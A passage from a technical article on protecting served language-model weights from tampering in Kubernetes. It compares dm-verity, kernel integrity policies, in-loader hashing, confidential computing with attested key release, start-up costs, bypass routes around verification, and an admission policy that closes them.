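The kernel's dm-verity feature uses the same kind of hash tree but covers a block device, which is a disk or anything that Linux can treat as one. The pipeline puts the verified files into a read-only disk image:

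```sh
# In the pipeline; the second command prints the root hash
mkfs.erofs chat-70b.erofs chat-70b/
veritysetup format chat-70b.erofs chat-70b.hashes

# On the node, with administrator rights
veritysetup open chat-70b.erofs chat-70b chat-70b.hashes <root hash>
mount -o ro /dev/mapper/chat-70b /models/chat-70b
```

The root hash covers the file system itself, including names and directories. If someone adds chat_template.jinja, renames a shard or swaps two files, the image changes and the affected reads fail, so the team doesn't need a separate test for extra files.

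dm-verity also works with network storage. A cloud disk attached to the node is a block device, and in principle so is an image file on a shared file server once Linux attaches it as a virtual disk. The node then verifies each block that the storage returns. This closes the gap even if other pods can write to the image file, though they can still cause an outage by damaging it.

An ordinary init container lacks the rights to run the last two commands. A storage driver or another privileged program on the node has to run them, and that program needs the root hash from a place an attacker can't edit. Every new version of the model also needs a new image.

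Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models for customers on confidential hardware, packages weights this way with an open-source tool called Modelwrap. It measured a storage overhead of about 0.8 percent, which agrees with the arithmetic above. Building an image took 4 minutes 5 seconds for a 183 GB model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for a 554 GB model. At that rate, roughly 0.7 GB per second, a 140 GB model would take a little over three minutes, once per model version.

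Verification adds time whenever the weights are read from disk. On fast local disks with nothing in the cache, Tinfoil found that loading took about 80 percent longer with verification. This is close to the worst case, because with a slow disk most of the hashing would happen while the system was waiting for data anyway. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity is not involved in answering requests.

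Newer kernels narrow the difference. Biggers (2025), in *[PATCH 4/4] dm-verity*, changed the code to hash two blocks at once and measured roughly 35 percent more throughput on uncached reads, though he warned that the figure "jumps around a lot". The covering message, *[PATCH 0/4] Optimize dm-verity using 2-way interleaved SHA-256 hashing*, reports gains for hashing alone of up to 98 percent on x86 processors and 70 percent on Arm. Tinfoil expects the change to reach its service with Linux 6.19. If the 35 percent gain carried over to Tinfoil's hardware, the penalty would fall from 80 percent to about 33 percent, since $1.8/1.35 \approx 1.33$. *[PATCH v2 6/6] fsverity*, from September 2025, reports a similar gain for fs-verity.

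### Kernel rules about which files to trust

fs-verity does not decide which digests are acceptable. Two other parts of Linux can. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) follows a policy for the whole machine that specifies which files to hash and what to do with the results. In its measuring mode, it records the hashes, which helps an investigator but doesn't stop vLLM from reading an altered shard. In its appraisal mode, it requires a valid signature attached to the file. IMA can use an fs-verity digest in place of a hash of the full file, which spares the kernel a complete read.

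Appraisal rejects an ordinary file that an attacker substitutes for a signed shard, because the file has no valid signature. This fixes the main weakness of fs-verity without a wrapper around vLLM. However, the policy is set for the whole node, so the platform team has to write it, and a mistake can block unrelated programs. The team also has to make sure the policy covers the weight files as the container sees them. Appraisal still accepts a withdrawn version if its signature is valid.

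The second feature, Integrity Policy Enforcement, can allow an operation only on files with a particular fs-verity digest or a verified signature. The documentation's example is running a program, but a model server reads weights as data, so a team should test whether such a rule applies to those reads before relying on it.

### Hashing inside the loader

A model server could also verify the weights as it loads them. It would read a shard into its own memory, hash those bytes, compare the digest with a trusted list and take the tensors from the same bytes. Later changes to the file on the volume would not affect that load, because the server would not read the file again. This would work on any kind of storage and need no rights on the node.

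The loader has to copy the data into private memory before hashing. If it only maps the file, the kernel may drop a page after the hash and fetch it again from the volume, and the second version may differ. The loader also has to withhold the tensors until the digest matches. vLLM and its libraries read the configuration, tokenizer and chat template through separate code, which must take the same steps.

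If four processes each load a quarter of a large model onto their own GPU, none of them needs to read a whole file, and a whole-file digest can't verify the part that each one reads. The manifest would need a digest for each tensor or for smaller pieces of each file, such as the 1 GB pieces that the OpenSSF tool can produce. NVIDIA's ModelStreamer would have the same problem.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* describes a prototype that hashes weights on the GPU. The paper, by two researchers at Intel Labs, estimates that a CPU needs several minutes to hash 100 GB. It also warns that an attacker with access to GPU memory or the hardware connection to the GPU could change the weights after the CPU has verified them, which a file check would miss. Hashing on the GPU checks the weights after they have crossed that connection.

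The paper includes a PyTorch loader that verifies models as they load, and GPU hashing works on current hardware. Its comparison of capabilities leaves hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification to a future Intel feature, so the prototype does not yet protect the check from someone who controls the machine. The paper also claims less than a millisecond of delay per gigabyte. That implies more than 1,000 GB per second, roughly the full GPU memory bandwidth it gives, so the figure cannot include reading the model from storage.

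The gap between verifying and loading returns in one of the paper's code listings. The command-line verifier reads the whole file into memory, hashes it and returns the digest and a verdict, but not the bytes, so a server that opens the file afterwards reads it a second time. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes a similar separation for the company's packaged model servers, where the operator runs the check with the model-signing tool.

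### Releasing the key only to approved software

All the checks so far depend on the node being trustworthy, but an administrator who controls it can alter the kernel that does the hashing. Confidential computing reduces this dependence by running the workload in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so that the host's operator can't read or change it. The processor also signs a report about the software that the virtual machine started with, a process called attestation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* adds that such environments disable breakpoints and other debugging features that an operator could otherwise use to watch or alter the program.

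Confidential Containers, a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project, brings this to Kubernetes by running each pod in its own small virtual machine. NVIDIA has published a reference design that uses it for model serving. For the chat service, the procedure would be:

1. The model's owner builds and signs the vLLM image, encrypts the 140 GB of weights and writes a policy for releasing the key, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.
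2. The platform operator and the supplier of the confidential software register the expected values for the virtual machine, its rules, the vLLM image and the state of the GPU.
3. Kubernetes schedules the pod as usual. The encrypted weights can be part of the image, on a mounted volume or in a store that the pod contacts after it starts (NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* permits all three).
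4. The pod's virtual machine sends signed evidence about itself and the GPU to a key service.
5. The key service compares the evidence with the registered values and the owner's policy. If they match, it releases the key.
6. The pod decrypts the weights in protected memory, and vLLM loads them.

Encryption keeps the weights secret from someone who copies the volume or the node's disk. Releasing the key only to approved software also ties the weights to that software, because a server with a different image or different rules gets no key. The decision to release the key is made outside the cluster. A user can remove an init container's check by deleting the container, but if a user changes the approved software, the key service does not release the key. If each model version has its own key, the owner can also withdraw a version by telling the service to stop releasing that key. New pods then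 cannot load the old weights, which they still could if the only check were the old signature.

### Encrypted weights can still be the wrong weights

The key service verifies the software that requests the key, not the quality or origin of the encrypted model. If somebody replaced a shard before the owner encrypted the weights, the service will still release the key for the altered model to a genuine server. The pipeline therefore has to run its import check before encryption, and the encryption job has to read the same copy that the pipeline verified.

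Encryption does not necessarily detect changes either. In some modes, flipping a bit in the encrypted file flips the same bit in the decrypted weight, so an attacker can alter weights without being able to read them. Authenticated encryption, such as AES-GCM, prevents this by making decryption fail on altered data. The team should check whether its tools use it.

Finally, tying the weights to approved software does not stop that software from loading other weights. Someone who can edit the deployment could leave the encrypted model in place and point the approved vLLM image to an unencrypted copy of a different model. To prevent that, the rules inside the virtual machine have to fix the server's arguments, environment variables and mounts. Cohere, which sells language models to companies, describes a deployment on Azure in which attestation covers the boot process, a dm-verity root file system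 and an enforced policy on containers and processes. If such a policy did not fix the model path, attestation would still succeed when the server loaded the wrong model.

An attestation report covers the state of the machine at launch, but a model server loads its weights later. Tinfoil therefore puts the dm-verity root hash of the weights on the kernel's command line, which the hardware includes in its report. Each later read from the model disk must then match that hash, even if the host's operator replaces the disk's contents after launch. The hash would not cover an adapter or model that the server fetches from elsewhere.

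This also lets customers verify the weights. For a public model, anyone can download the same Hugging Face commit, rebuild the image and compare root hashes. For a private model, customers can confirm only that the hash has not changed since their last check. If Prime Intellect's service had worked this way, a client that compared the hash on 8 November should have rejected the substitute model instead of receiving its answers for 53 hours. This check doesn't require encrypting the weights, although Tinfoil can also encrypt them and give the key only to a verified machine.

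The guarantee depends on the processor and GPU makers, the correctness of the approved software and whoever registers the expected values. If an intruder exploits a flaw in vLLM after launch, the report about the launch doesn't change. Anthropic's paper covers only the time when the model is answering requests. It excludes, for example, insecure backups of the weights, though an unencrypted copy left in a storage bucket would defeat the secrecy these steps provide.

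The hardware also limits the choice of nodes. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires every GPU on a node to be in confidential mode and rules out both of NVIDIA's methods for dividing a GPU among workloads. This matters little for a 70-billion-parameter model, which needs whole GPUs, but it makes small models expensive to protect. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "near-native performance" for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, but a team should measure loading time and answering speed on its own model before committing to the design.

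## What verification costs at start-up, and who can leave it out

Supporters of the four approaches also disagree on two practical points. A check in the pod delays every new server, and people who deploy models can forget or avoid a check that depends on their own pod specification.

### The time to hash 140 GB

A verifier reads the weights from storage and hashes them, and the slower of these steps sets the pace. If $W$ is the size of the weights, $n$ the number of processor cores at work, $h$ the rate at which one core hashes and $s$ the rate at which storage delivers data, then

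$$T_{\text{hash}} \approx \frac{W}{\min(nh,\ s)}$$

eBASH (2026), a public benchmarking project, measures hash functions in processor cycles per byte. In eBASH's tests, SHA-256 took 2.05 cycles per byte on one processor and 1.53 on another. At 3 GHz, that means 1.5 to 2.0 GB per second, so one core needs 71 to 96 seconds for the 140 GB in the running example.

These speeds depend on special processor instructions for SHA-256. CryptoHives' *Windows X64 AMD Ryzen 5 7600X Hash Benchmarks* found that the instructions made SHA-256 about 4.5 times faster on an AMD desktop chip. By that ratio, a core without them would need 5 to 7 minutes.

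BLAKE3, which the OpenSSF signing tool also supports, took 1.72 and 1.66 cycles per byte on eBASH's two processors and was faster than SHA-256 on only one. These figures come from messages of 2 and 4 KB, but BLAKE3 can process many 1 KB pieces of a file at once, so it is probably much faster on a 5 GB shard. A team that switches to BLAKE3 needs a second manifest, because the digests on Hugging Face are SHA-256.

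More cores help if the verifier uses them. The hand-written script in the pod example runs `sha256sum --check`, which hashes one file at a time. Replacing its last line with this command hashes up to sixteen files at once:

```sh
xargs -d '\n' -n 1 -P 16 sh -c \
  'printf "%s\n" "$1" | sha256sum --check --strict --quiet' _ \
  < /trusted/manifest.sha256
```

With thirty equal shards, each of the sixteen cores hashes one or two, and the work takes 5 to 6 seconds if storage supplies the data fast enough. Using more than thirty cores would not make it faster, because a single core must hash each shard from start to finish. A manifest with digests of smaller pieces removes that limit.

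| What sets the pace | Rate | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One core, SHA-256 | 1.5–2.0 GB/s | 71–96 s |
| Sixteen cores, thirty shards | 22–29 GB/s | 5–6 s |
| Storage at 5 GB/s | 5 GB/s | 28 s |
| Storage at 0.5 GB/s | 0.5 GB/s | 4 min 40 s |
| Storage at the download speed in Dong's figures | 0.12–0.17 GB/s | 14–19 min |

An early README for the model-signing tool gives times for verifying a 14 GB model with Sigstore. On a machine with 48 virtual cores, Sigstore took 11.8 seconds when it hashed the files in sequence and 1.8 seconds when it hashed 1 GB pieces in parallel. On a machine with two virtual cores and 4 GB of memory, both methods took about two minutes, which suggests that the disk was the bottleneck. At the same speeds, a 140 GB model would take about 2 minutes in sequence or 18 seconds in parallel on the larger machine, and about 20 minutes on the smaller one. The README's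 times come from a single run of a version older than 1.0, so a team should measure its own nodes.

The container's settings affect verification time as much as the node does. A Kubernetes CPU limit of one core limits the verifier to the speed in the first row of the table on any machine. Sigstore's sample pod for signing models inside a cluster has this limit, so a team that copies it for verification will wait longer than necessary.

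### Compared with the rest of start-up

Loading the weights is a small part of starting a small model. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed vLLM 0.20 on machines that had not served the model before. A start took from 57 seconds for a model with 1.3 billion parameters to 85 seconds for one with 14 billion. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it took 74.3 seconds:

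| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Compiling the model | 24.4 s |
| Setting up the engine | 17.2 s |
| Measuring how much GPU memory is free for requests | 12.6 s |
| Starting the processes | 7.5 s |
| Loading the weights | 6.9 s |

Other steps took the remaining seconds. That model's weights take up about 15 GB, so hashing them from the same disk would add about 7 to 10 seconds to start-up, or 9 to 14 percent, which few teams would notice.

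Verification takes a larger share of start-up time as the model grows. At the same loading speed, about 2.2 GB per second, 140 GB would take 64 seconds to load. Even if the other steps took no longer than for the small model, start-up would take about 130 seconds, and a separate pass over the files to verify them would add another 64. Dong's team started a 70-billion-parameter service from a node's disk in about one minute, and the same pass would double that time.

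Start-up time also varies between vLLM versions. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) compared nine major releases with one model and found that the slowest took more than four times as long to start as the fastest. The share of start-up time spent on hashing therefore depends on the version.

Compiling is the longest step, so teams have a reason to save the compiled code and share it between servers. In CAIRN, a system built by Kim and colleagues, the first server to start a model puts the weights and compiled code in a memory pool that the other servers read. Start-up on the other servers fell to between 11 and 21 seconds. These servers had no checkpoint of their own, so an init container would have had no files to hash.

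A shared compile cache also brings in code that neither the image digest nor the weights' manifest covers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the cache was only 34 MB, so hashing it takes almost no time. But Kim and colleagues found that compiled files from two servers differed in a few bytes of timing data. A team therefore has to record the digests of the one copy it shares, because a second build would not match them.

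### When hashing speeds up the load

If the shards that the verifier read are still in Linux's memory cache when vLLM opens them, vLLM does not have to fetch them from storage again. The real cost of the check is then

$$\Delta = T_{\text{hash}} + T_{\text{load, warm}} - T_{\text{load, cold}}$$

Kabakibo and colleagues measured how long models take to load when their files are already in memory. A 16-billion-parameter model, about 32 GB, took nearly five seconds, and the time grew in proportion to size, which implies about 22 seconds for 140 GB. With a disk that delivers 2.2 GB per second, a multi-core verifier takes 64 seconds to check those 140 GB. If the files stay in memory, vLLM then loads them in about 22 seconds instead of 64, so verification adds about 22 seconds. If nothing stays in memory, it adds the full 64.

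A parallel verifier might shorten the start. *InstantInfer* (2026) describes vLLM and similar servers reading tensors from disk one after another, which leaves much of the hardware's bandwidth unused. If a disk can deliver 10 GB per second to a program that reads many shards at once, hashing takes 14 seconds. A loader that gets only 2.2 GB per second from the same disk would need 64 seconds cold, while a verified start would take 36 seconds: 14 to hash the files and 22 to load them from cache. These figures combine separate measurements from different machines, so they show only that the effect is possible.

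Memory does not help in several common cases:

- **The node has too little free memory.** With 100 GB free, the verifier pushes the first shards out of memory while it reads the last ones. vLLM then starts with the first shard, fetches it again, and can push out the later shards before it reaches them.
- **The verifier has a low memory limit.** Linux counts cached file data against the container that first read it, so a container with a 2 GiB limit can leave at most about 2 GiB behind.
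- **The loader bypasses the cache.** Direct I/O and tools that stream weights straight into GPU memory do this.
- **The storage driver discards the data.** Some drivers that present a bucket as a directory keep nothing once a program closes the file.

### Many replicas at once

Autoscaling starts new servers when traffic rises, which is when a delay does the most harm. Kabakibo and colleagues found peaks of 2 to 20 times the average load in public traces of production traffic.

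Suppose twenty replicas of the chat service start on twenty nodes and share a file server that delivers 10 GB per second in total. Each pod gets 0.5 GB per second, so hashing takes 280 seconds. Without a useful cache, loading the weights takes another 280 seconds. Kubernetes reserves each pod's GPUs before its init container runs, so they sit idle during hashing. With four GPUs per replica, that idle time totals more than six GPU-hours.

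Keeping a copy on each node's own disk avoids the shared bottleneck. Replicas on the same node can also share the cached file data, but each verifier must still compute the hashes.

That computation competes with other work on the node. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues built a replacement container while two models were starting. The starts took 18.1 and 18.6 seconds, compared with 15.9 and 14.5 without the build. A verifier that uses every core could similarly slow other work. A verifier limited to, say, eight cores would hash 140 GB in about 10 seconds and leave the rest of a large node free.

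### When one result can serve many pods

Hashing the weights once and letting later pods rely on the recorded result saves start-up time. This is safe if the record identifies the bytes that were hashed and nobody can change them afterwards.

A digest-pinned image volume meets both conditions for everyone except an administrator of the node. So does fs-verity, as long as the server opens the measured file. For a cache directory on a node's disk, a trusted agent can hash each new copy, then let pods read it but not write to it. The agent should store its record where other pods can't write, and identify the model by the digest of its manifest. A record that identified the model by a path such as "/cache/chat-70b" would have the flaw that Kyverno fixed in its image cache, where the content behind a name could change.

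Checking a file's size and modification time instead of its digest catches most accidents in milliseconds. It doesn't stop an attacker, who can write a file of the same size and restore the original modification time.

Approval needs a separate record from the file check. Once the node has verified that a directory matches manifest M, that result holds as long as the files cannot change, but the team can withdraw its approval of M at any time, for instance because the version is faulty. Each pod can therefore reuse the result of the file check but should look up the current list of approved manifests, which is a few kilobytes of text.

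Caching the verification result on a writable volume falls short of OpenSSF's advice to verify a model at every use. Re-reading the approval list at every start and letting the kernel protect the files come close to following that advice, with far less start-up work than verifying the model each time.

### Ways to leave a check out

A pod's writer has the simplest ways to avoid verification. Sigstore's operator ignores pods without its label, so the writer can leave the label out. Sigstore's *Model Validation Controller*, a later README for the operator, uses the label `validation.ml.sigstore.dev/ml`, whose value is the name of a ModelValidation object. The writer can therefore also choose a more permissive object in the same namespace.

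According to the README, pod annotations can also override the object's settings. A user who sets `validation.ml.sigstore.dev/ignore-unsigned-files` to "true" gets the lenient test, which would accept an added chat template. Another annotation lists paths to leave out of verification. A team should test whether that list can exempt files that the signature covers.

Someone can keep the verifier in a pod and still bypass it, for instance by pointing the server at another directory. They could also add the line `restartPolicy: Always` to the hand-written verifier. This setting turns an init container into a sidecar, and Kubernetes starts the server without waiting for a sidecar to finish, so a failed hash would no longer stop vLLM.

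The operator's continuous mode uses the same kind of sidecar. The README describes a readiness probe that reflects the verification result, but Kubernetes waits for a startup probe, not a readiness probe, before it starts the next container. An administrator should therefore confirm that vLLM waits for the first verification.

People with more permissions can edit the ModelValidation object or avoid the check altogether. Kyverno's PolicyException object exempts workloads from a policy without changing the policy, so anyone who can create one can skip the policy. Anyone who can delete a webhook's configuration can remove the check for the whole cluster. SUSE's *Threat Model*, which applies a list of threats from the Kubernetes security group to SUSE's own admission controller, includes this threat.

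That list also includes namespaces the administrator has exempted. Sigstore's operator skips any namespace with the label `validation.ml.sigstore.dev/ignore: "true"`, and its own namespace has this label. Anyone who can label a namespace can therefore turn off model verification there.

A webhook whose failure policy is Ignore fails open, which is harder to notice. With the operator, such a failure would leave a pod with the correct label but no init container. According to SUSE, someone can make a webhook fail on purpose by flooding it with traffic or by submitting workloads that take a long time to evaluate. SUSE's controller fails closed by default.

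An installation choice can accidentally have the same result. The operator's README describes a development configuration that installs the operator without its webhook. With that configuration, the ModelValidation objects would exist and the pods would carry their labels, but nothing would read the weight files.

Finally, a server that downloads a repository or loads an adapter by itself bypasses the verified directory.

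### A policy that requires the verifier

Admission control never reads the weights, but it can close most of these routes because each one appears in the pod specification. Published volume policies are a useful start. Alauda's *Volume Security Policy* gives Kyverno rules that accept only certain volume types. Its main list excludes host paths and image volumes, so a team that packages weights as images would have to add image volumes. The list accepts persistent volume claims with any name.

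The policy below is stricter and covers only the chat service. It uses the same built-in policy type as the digest rule for image volumes, and it runs after all mutating webhooks:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: chat-70b-verified
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
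      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - message: "Only the model-store claim (read-only) and shm are allowed."
    expression: >-
      object.spec.volumes.all(v,
        (has(v.persistentVolumeClaim) &&
         v.persistentVolumeClaim.claimName == 'model-store' &&
         v.persistentVolumeClaim.readOnly == true) ||
        (v.name == 'shm' && has(v.emptyDir)))
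  - message: "Mount the weights at /models/chat-70b in every container."
    expression: >-
      (object.spec.initContainers + object.spec.containers).all(c,
        c.volumeMounts.all(m,
          (m.name == 'weights' && m.mountPath == '/models/chat-70b' &&
           m.subPath == 'chat-70b') ||
          (m.name == 'shm' && m.mountPath == '/dev/shm')))
  - message: "The approved verifier must run first, without changes."
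    expression: >-
      size(object.spec.initContainers) == 1 &&
      object.spec.initContainers.all(c,
        c.image == 'registry.example.com/verify-chat-70b@sha256:7d3a...90be' &&
        !has(c.command) && !has(c.args) && !has(c.env) &&
        !has(c.envFrom) && !has(c.restartPolicy))
  - message: "vLLM must load the local model in offline mode."
    expression: >-
      size(object.spec.containers) == 1 &&
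      object.spec.containers.all(c,
        c.image.startsWith('registry.example.com/vllm@sha256:') &&
        !has(c.command) && c.args == ['/models/chat-70b'] &&
        !has(c.envFrom) && size(c.env) == 1 &&
        c.env[0].name == 'HF_HUB_OFFLINE' && c.env[0].value == '1')
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: chat-70b-verified
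spec:
  policyName: chat-70b-verified
  validationActions: ["Deny"]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: chat
```

The shortened digest has to be written out in full. If a pod lacks a field that an expression needs, the evaluation usually fails, and `failurePolicy: Fail` then causes the request to be refused.

If a pod's author changes the argument to example-org/chat-70b, the first three rules pass because the volume, the mounts and the verifier are all correct. The last rule fails because the argument is not /models/chat-70b, and the API server refuses the pod with the message about offline mode. A pod that sets `restartPolicy: Always` on the verifier or replaces the verifier's command with `true` fails the third rule.

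The rule on volumes excludes host paths, image volumes and other claims. It also excludes the volume that normally gives pods an access token for the Kubernetes API, so the pod from the earlier example has to set `automountServiceAccountToken: false`, along with `readOnly: true` on its claim. A model server rarely needs that token, and omitting it leaves an attacker less to steal. The small in-memory volume called `shm` is included because servers that split a model over several GPUs often need it.

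A real service will need more arguments, such as the number of GPUs. The administrator should permit each one by name, because some vLLM arguments load other files. The limit of one main container also blocks logging sidecars until somebody adds them to the rule. Because the policy is this rigid, a company with fifty models would generate such rules from a template or read the permitted values from a parameter object.

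A team that uses image volumes would replace the claim in the first rule with a condition on the registry and a full digest, and would still need a signature check on that digest. A team that uses Sigstore's operator would require the operator's label with a fixed value, refuse every annotation that begins with `validation.ml.sigstore.dev/`, and require the injected init container. Because the policy runs after the operator's webhook, it refuses any pod that the webhook missed.

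The binding selects the namespace by a label that Kubernetes sets and nobody can change, so a namespace owner can't opt out. Users could still run a model server in another namespace. A resource quota of zero GPUs in the other namespaces prevents this for models that need a GPU.

The policy covers updates because Kubernetes lets users change a container's image in an existing pod. It doesn't cover debugging containers that users add to a running pod, or commands they run inside the pod. Those need separate permissions, which few people should hold in this namespace. Kubernetes' baseline security level should also be enabled, because it forbids privileged containers and use of the node's network.

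Every rule needs a test pod that it should reject. For example, one of Alauda's sample policies restricts host paths with two `foreach` blocks in the same rule, but YAML allows a field name only once. Depending on the software that reads the file, the policy either fails to load or keeps only one block, and may lose the list of permitted paths.

### Outgoing traffic and write access

The admission policy sets offline mode, and a short network policy backs it up:

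```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-outgoing-traffic
  namespace: chat
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
```

This stops every pod in the namespace from opening outgoing connections, but vLLM can still answer requests that reach it. An ordinary network volume keeps working because the node, not the pod, connects to the file server. The rule would break KServe's storage initializer, which downloads from inside the pod, and some bucket drivers that run as sidecars. It would also break servers that spread one model over several pods.

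If pods must reach a bucket, the network policy can only allow IP address ranges. Large cloud stores use the same addresses for all customers' buckets, so a rule that allows the team's bucket also allows an attacker's. The cloud provider's own network controls can usually restrict access to named buckets, but it is often better to have a separate job download the weights, so that the serving pods need no outgoing access.

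The policy fixes the claim's name, and the verifier compares the files with the manifest. If a user deletes model-store and creates a claim of the same name on a different volume, the check fails. Someone with write access to the storage could still change the files after the check and before they are loaded, so the file server should also limit write access to the import job.

Once only one identity has write access, the in-pod check mainly catches corruption, mistakes and misuse of that identity. A team in that position may reasonably decide that hashing once per node is enough.

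### The four approaches compared

The table assumes that the cluster already verifies container images, and that the team has not yet added the policies above.

| | Weights as an image | Check in the pipeline | Check in the pod | Check at every read, or before releasing a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay at each start | None if the node has the image; otherwise a 140 GB download | None | From a few seconds to several minutes, less any gain from cached data | Slower reads (Tinfoil measured 80 percent longer loading in a near-worst case), or an exchange with the key service |
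| Controls the upstream repository | Cannot change a packaged version; a bad import passes | Stopped if the digests come from an independent source | Cannot change an approved version; a bad import passes | Cannot change an approved version; a bad import passes |
| Can write to the bucket or volume | Cannot change the bytes behind a digest | Can replace files after the import | Can replace files after the check | With dm-verity, can cause an outage but not a swap |
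| Can write to the node's cache | Other pods cannot change the image; a node administrator can | Can replace the copy | Caught at the next pod start, unless the change comes after the check | Caught on reading; confidential hardware also covers node administrators |
| Can edit the deployment | Can mount other weights | Can load from another address | Can remove the verifier or change its path | Can load an unprotected copy, unless the rules fix the server's arguments |
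| Ease of omission | Easy: use another type of volume | Easy: load files that the pipeline never saw | Easy: leave out the label or init container | Harder when a key service outside the cluster decides; otherwise easy |
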